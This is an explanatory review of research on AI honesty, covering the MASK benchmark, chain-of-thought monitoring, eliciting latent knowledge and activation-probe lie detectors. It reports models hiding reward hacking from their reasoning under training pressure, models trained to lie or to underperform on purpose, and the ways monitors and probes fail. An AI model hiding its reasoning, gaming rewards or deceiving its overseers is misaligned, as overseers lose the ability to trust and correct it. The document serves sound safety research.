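In many MASK scenarios, a user or company wants the model to say something false. The researchers filtered out prompts that directly told the model to "lie" or "fabricate", but one of the six categories tests whether a model will write disinformation when asked. In another category, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) privately gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something else.

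Whether such cases should count as dishonesty depends on who is deceived. If a campaign manager has a model write a false leaflet, the leaflet misleads the voters but not the manager. It can fairly be called dishonest toward the voters. But a monitor at the company running the model can see both the order and the leaflet, and correctly learns that the model will write false leaflets. The model has failed to refuse a bad request, which is quite different from deceiving its own overseers.

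MASK mixes these cases together, but its results do not depend on the disinformation prompts alone, since models lied in all six categories. Woodside and Hendrycks raised the general objection in 2022, noting that research on honesty used contrived situations and goaded models into lying. The MASK scenarios are more realistic than most earlier ones, but they still give the model a reason to lie.

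### Consistency

A contradiction does not prove dishonesty, since a model may hold contradictory beliefs. Ren and colleagues sensibly do not count a lie when a model's neutral answers contradict each other.

Consistency is an even weaker sign of honesty. In one MASK category, "doubling down", the model is led to produce a falsehood and then asked to confirm what it said. A test that rewarded only consistency would score a model that dishonestly repeats the falsehood above one that contradicts itself by admitting it. Because larger models are more consistent, such tests will also catch fewer of them, whether or not they have become more honest.

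### Faithful reasoning

An explanation is faithful if it describes what led to the answer, and the made-up explanations of 2021 did not. A chain of thought can be more faithful because the model writes it before the answer and can use it to work the answer out.

A model's reasoning may contain things that its answer leaves out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer without scoring the reasoning directly. A model trained not to show bad intentions in its answers may therefore still write them in its reasoning, where a monitor can read them. This advantage is lost if training also penalises the reasoning.

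Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes this happening by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for reward hacking, which means earning the reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

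If actual hacks rose in line with the signs, there were 126 at the end of the run for every 100 at the start, and silent hacks rose from 11 to about 46. Anyone judging the run by the model's words would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by a quarter. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

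OpenAI had a similar accident with a milder outcome. During part of the training for several of its models, the automated graders could see the models' written reasoning. The company found no measurable loss in how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading that reasoning (monitorability). Redwood Research, a safety organisation, mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

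The reviewer still saw a gap. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned power-seeking goals in one in a thousand of those attempts, and the grader marked down only the attempts that did, the model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while its general monitorability score hardly changed. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the accident had taught the models to leave out something of this kind.

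The results of the two accidents are compatible. Google's penalty targeted hacking, and the model could avoid it by not mentioning the hacking, while OpenAI's graders could see the reasoning but seem to have made little use of it. But hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it faithful. According to Redwood Research, training on final answers alone can also change how a model reasons in writing, and newer models may pick up uninformative reasoning from the older models whose outputs they train on.

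### Making models more honest

Ren and colleagues tried two remedies on small Llama 2 models: a line in the system prompt asking for honest and truthful responses, and a form of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) that shifts a model's activations towards those it has when told to be honest. The table shows how many percentage points each remedy added to the share of MASK examples without a lie.

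| Remedy | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Request for honesty | +12.2 | +8.8 |
| Fine-tuning for honesty | +6.6 | +13.1 |

For the smaller model, simply asking worked better than training.

In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) steered models towards honesty without any training. They compared a model's activations on prompts meant to bring out honest and dishonest behaviour, took the main direction of difference, and added it to the activations as the model generated text. They steered most strongly around the middle layers and more weakly towards the first and last layers. Honesty on MASK rose from 20.8% to 38.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, and the method beat fine-tuning on both models where they compared the two. Steering a single layer was less reliable. It helped one model more than steering across layers did, but made two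 others less honest.

These are real gains from a low base, and even the improved Llama failed to give an honest answer in 62% of cases. The scores appear to count explicitly honest answers, so some of the improvement may come from models answering questions they used to dodge, without lying any less. Both the fine-tuning and the steering rely on what happens inside a model when a prompt calls for honesty or dishonesty, and a model that lies without being prompted to may not show the same pattern.

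## Latent knowledge and lie detection

MASK takes a model's neutral answers as its beliefs, so it cannot catch a model that also lies in neutral conversations. To catch such a model, a monitor needs access to its latent knowledge, meaning what the model has worked out internally, whether or not this appears in its outputs. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem of training a model to report this knowledge. It came out in December 2021, three months after *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, so the connection between the two is made in hindsight.

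### The guarded vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera, and the video looks just as good. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense contain the information that the thief will tamper with the camera, but nobody can learn this from the video.

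The natural remedy is to add a reporter, a second part that uses the predictor's computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers can train the reporter on simple plans, for which people know the right answers, and hope it also answers honestly about plans too complicated for anyone to follow.

This training could produce a reporter that is either a direct translator, which translates what the predictor has computed into human terms, or a human simulator, which answers with its prediction of what a person watching the video would conclude.

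| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | "No" | "Yes" |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data, because people would mislabel the third. The two reporters agree on both, so they get the same training score. If people do mislabel some examples, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

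In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into a theorem about training methods that judge a system only by its behaviour and are indifferent between systems that perform equally well. If the evaluator would make mistakes anywhere outside the training data, such a method may produce a simulator of the evaluator, even if all the feedback during training was correct. If the evaluator's mistakes also occur during training and follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system will be a simulator.

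The paper's title is stronger than its main theorem, which shows that a risk exists but not how likely it is. Real training methods may favour one reporter over the other, and Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that direct translation would be the most natural way to answer. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model.

### Reading answers from activations

Burns, Ye and colleagues tried such a method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their coauthor Jacob Steinhardt also coauthored "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety". When a reader asked why *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* did not mention eliciting latent knowledge, Woodside replied that it covered only empirical work, and that the forthcoming paper by Burns and colleagues could be viewed as an empirical attempt at something similar.

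The method uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. It needs no right answers:

1. Write each yes-or-no question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations. Subtract the average for all "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe does not just detect the last word.
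3. Train the probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising this loss:

Loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term rewards consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything has zero loss on this term. The second term rewards confidence and penalizes that probe by 0.25. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

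Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to see whether the model would copy the pattern. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result is the closest to the vault problem, but it comes from a single model, since the wrong answers hardly affected most of the others.

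However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions instead of truth. For example, a probe has a loss of exactly zero if it gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question contains the letter k, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it doesn't.

The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether training finds them. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews that the model had to classify as positive or negative. The probe's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and in many runs it perfectly predicted which word had been added. When they instead inserted a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe learned to predict her opinion, just as a probe in the vault problem could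 learn to predict what the person watching the video would think.

Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method with no consistency term, made predictions similar to the probe's. The consistency term therefore seems to have contributed little to the original results. The probe identified truth when truth was the most prominent difference between the examples.

### Lies on request and lies from training

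Most later detectors learn from labelled examples of honesty and lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared four of them at the UK's AI Security Institute:

- The Apollo probe, first published in 2025, reads the activations while the model gives its answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe, which is new, asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at its "yes" or "no".
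- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions about other things and looks at how likely the model is to say yes to each.
- The chain-of-thought judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the whole transcript, including the written reasoning.

They first told 31 open models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion weights, to lie about trivia questions they could answer correctly. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The judge does much better when it can read a model's reasoning. It scored 0.98 on Kimi K2.6 but 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning before it answers.

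Each score is a balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies that the detector flags and the share of honest statements that it doesn't flag. A detector that guesses at random or never flags anything scores 0.5.

A model instructed to lie may differ from one that learned to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a fault so that researchers can test ways of detecting it. They trained seven hidden behaviours into two versions of Qwen 27B and excluded one of the 14 resulting models because it did not lie reliably enough. One organism invents citations when asked about AI safety. Another deliberately does badly on mathematics questions asked in English. A third treats every user as a woman. When asked directly about the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and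 should deny it, then replies that it has no information.

| Detector (median score) | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

By AUROC, the Apollo probe still ranked the lie above the honest statement in about three of every four pairs, so it retained some signal. But Cooney and colleagues had set its alarm threshold on ordinary conversations, and that threshold no longer separated lies from honest statements. Setting a better threshold would require known lies of the new kind.

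Training doesn't fully explain the drop. When the researchers only instructed an ordinary Qwen model to keep the gender secret, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions already performed at or near chance. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 in that test, so training probably did cause its drop on the trained version.

The chain-of-thought judge scored 0.82 on the organisms, far above the others, but this is partly an artefact of selection. To confirm that each response was a lie, Cooney and colleagues kept only those whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief, and these are the easiest lies to catch by reading the reasoning. The test therefore excluded any model whose real reasons were left out of its chain of thought.

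### What an alarm is worth

Cooney and colleagues also corrected an earlier result. The original study reported that the Apollo probe caught at least 96% of lies while raising false alarms on 1% of honest responses. The released code set the threshold from the scores of individual word fragments, when it should have used the average score of each response. After correcting this error, they found that the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a role-playing test.

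Suppose one in every 1,000 statements a model makes is a lie. In 100,000 statements, the probe catches about 73 of the 100 lies and raises 999 false alarms on the 99,900 honest statements, so about 7% of its 1,072 alarms are real. At the original detection rate of 96%, about 9% would be real. If the false alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.1% and the probe still caught 73% of lies, 42% would be real, so the false alarm rate matters more here than the correction.

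Current detectors are not close to that. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on four models, and none caught even half of the lies on any model at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Alarms that are right 7% of the time can still be useful. A person would find about one lie in every 15 flagged statements, compared with about one in every 1,000 picked at random. This fits what Cooney and colleagues call the weak hope, that lie detectors can serve as one auditing tool among several. Their strong hope is that detectors could support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that a model is at least 95% likely not to believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope well out of reach, and the figures support both judgments.

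### Where known lies come from

To measure how many lies a detector catches, testers need statements they know to be lies. They must therefore already have a way to tell what the model believes, which is most of what a lie detector is supposed to provide.

A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying if it still believes that the sky is blue. But it may have come to believe the new claim, or have only learned to produce those words when asked. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of open model organisms from earlier research and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. If a lie detector finds nothing in such a model, the detector may be working correctly.

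They tried to avoid this problem by using the chain of thought to establish what the organism believes, while giving the probes only the answer or the reply to a follow-up question. The researchers also checked whether the beliefs affected tasks outside the training data. For instance, an organism that believes the user is a woman should choose feminine endings when asked to translate a sentence into French. The gender organisms acted on their belief in 60% of such cases with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one.

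This approach is reasonable but leaves out any lie that no existing method can confirm. A probe's failure in these tests is therefore more informative than its success. If a probe misses lies that are plain from the model's own reasoning, it is unlikely to do better on well-hidden ones, but it could catch the plain ones and still miss the rest.

### What probes learn instead of lying

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, and in those examples lying often coincides with something else. The clearest demonstration is in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), where a model learns through rewards to report a secret value, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. When the model talks to allies, the true value is also the answer it is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either one.

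On conversations with rivals, that probe's AUROC was 0.006, meaning it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to keep the truth out of its activations. The prompt states the secret value, so the second probe may only be detecting a copy of it. It also needed labelled examples of the model lying to rivals, which a monitor facing an unknown liar would not have.

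*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found similar confusions in eight published probes. The researchers had three models play characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the probes could tell the characters' false answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones. But the instruction to play a character appeared only with the false answers, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When the true and false answers followed the same instruction, the Did-You-Lie probe's AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 0.901 to 0.328.

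It is debatable whether a model is lying when it plays a flat-earther at someone's request. Von Klinski and colleagues count a role-played statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. A probe that instead judges the statement by the character's beliefs might not be wrong.

Their other tests suggest a less favorable explanation, that the Did-You-Lie probe treats disobedience as lying. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", ignores the format, while the wrong one, "[11]", follows it. The probe scored 0.141, and six of the other seven published probes also scored below chance. The remaining one scored 0.956, but its scores were reversed on other tests. A new probe, whose training included questions where the instructions required a false answer, scored 1.000 here and 0.976 on the characters.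 Its training data was designed to remove this confusion, so the 0.976 is more impressive.

A probe's performance depends heavily on its training examples. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes in different ways and found that the pair of prompts used to bring out honesty and dishonesty accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. The best single probe raised the average AUROC over ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best prompts for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but the researchers chose them after seeing the results. They recommend matching probes to the kind of deception an organisation is worried about, which only helps if the organisation can predict what kind it will face.

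The activations may well contain more than these probes extract. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on a dataset in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it did know. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.14, while a probe trained on half of the dataset scored 0.94 on the other half.

However, the second probe may have learned the wording of the replies. Al Zami and colleagues found that 125 of the 139 lies told by Llama 3.3 70B in this dataset were denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916, without using activations.

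They therefore compared lies and honest denials that used exactly the same words, "I do not know the answer." They built a detector by contrasting the model's activations on questions it can answer with its activations on questions nobody can answer. The detector separated the lies from the honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. This result is modest evidence that a detector can sometimes pick up a model's knowledge without relying on the words the model uses to deny it.

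### Harmful tendencies a model does not know about

Even a perfect lie detector would only reveal conflicts between a model's statements and its beliefs. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has harmful goals but is not aware enough of them to report them, even if it is honest. This resembles the earlier criticism of honest AI, that a model may seek power without knowing it. Auditors would have to look for the harmful behaviour directly in such a model.

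However, a model that pursues a sophisticated plan over many separate conversations may need to be aware of its goal to avoid getting caught. If so, the most dangerous models also have something to lie about. The objection is stronger for harmful habits that don't require a plan.

Models can also confess to hidden behaviours they don't have. Llama 3.3 70B, with no special training, confessed to four of the organisms' hidden behaviours in 17.5% to 20% of the questions about them. The ordinary Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. Anyone who asked Llama about its motives would therefore get false confessions as well as possible lies.

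### A predictor with no stake in the answer

The methods so far are meant to extract the truth from a model that might have an incentive to hide it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose building a system with no such incentive. If their design works, operators could ask it about hidden facts without first solving the whole problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

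The system estimates how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed body of data. Before training, a sorting step separates people's claims from established facts. In the vault example, the data would record that a guard reported the diamond safe at nine o'clock, but would not record its safety as a fact. An operator could then ask how likely it is that the diamond is in the vault, rather than what a guard would say.

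Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, so it does not favour answers that steer people. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest in the sense that its answers are calibrated and serve no strategy, though they can be wrong. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, which would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are rare to begin with and that training does not directly favour them.

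The proof assumes that dangerous predictors are rare and that training does not favour them. The proposal also requires data that nobody has selected adversarially and a sorting step that works. The paper gives requirements for that step but no finished algorithm. The proposal does not cover misuse, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to non-agentic systems, and they name an earlier version of this design. (Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers.) Their theorem is about training on an evaluator's verdicts, while this predictor learns from recorded data, so the two papers need not conflict.

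But the established facts in that data are measurements, completed computations and proofs, all of which people have been able to check. "The diamond is in the vault" and "the instruments show the diamond in the vault" could be both true or both false in every one of those records. In Bengio and colleagues' approach, the wider pattern of evidence has to determine what a factual statement means. The predictor avoids becoming another human simulator only if that evidence favours the reading about the diamond itself in cases where nobody can check the instruments.
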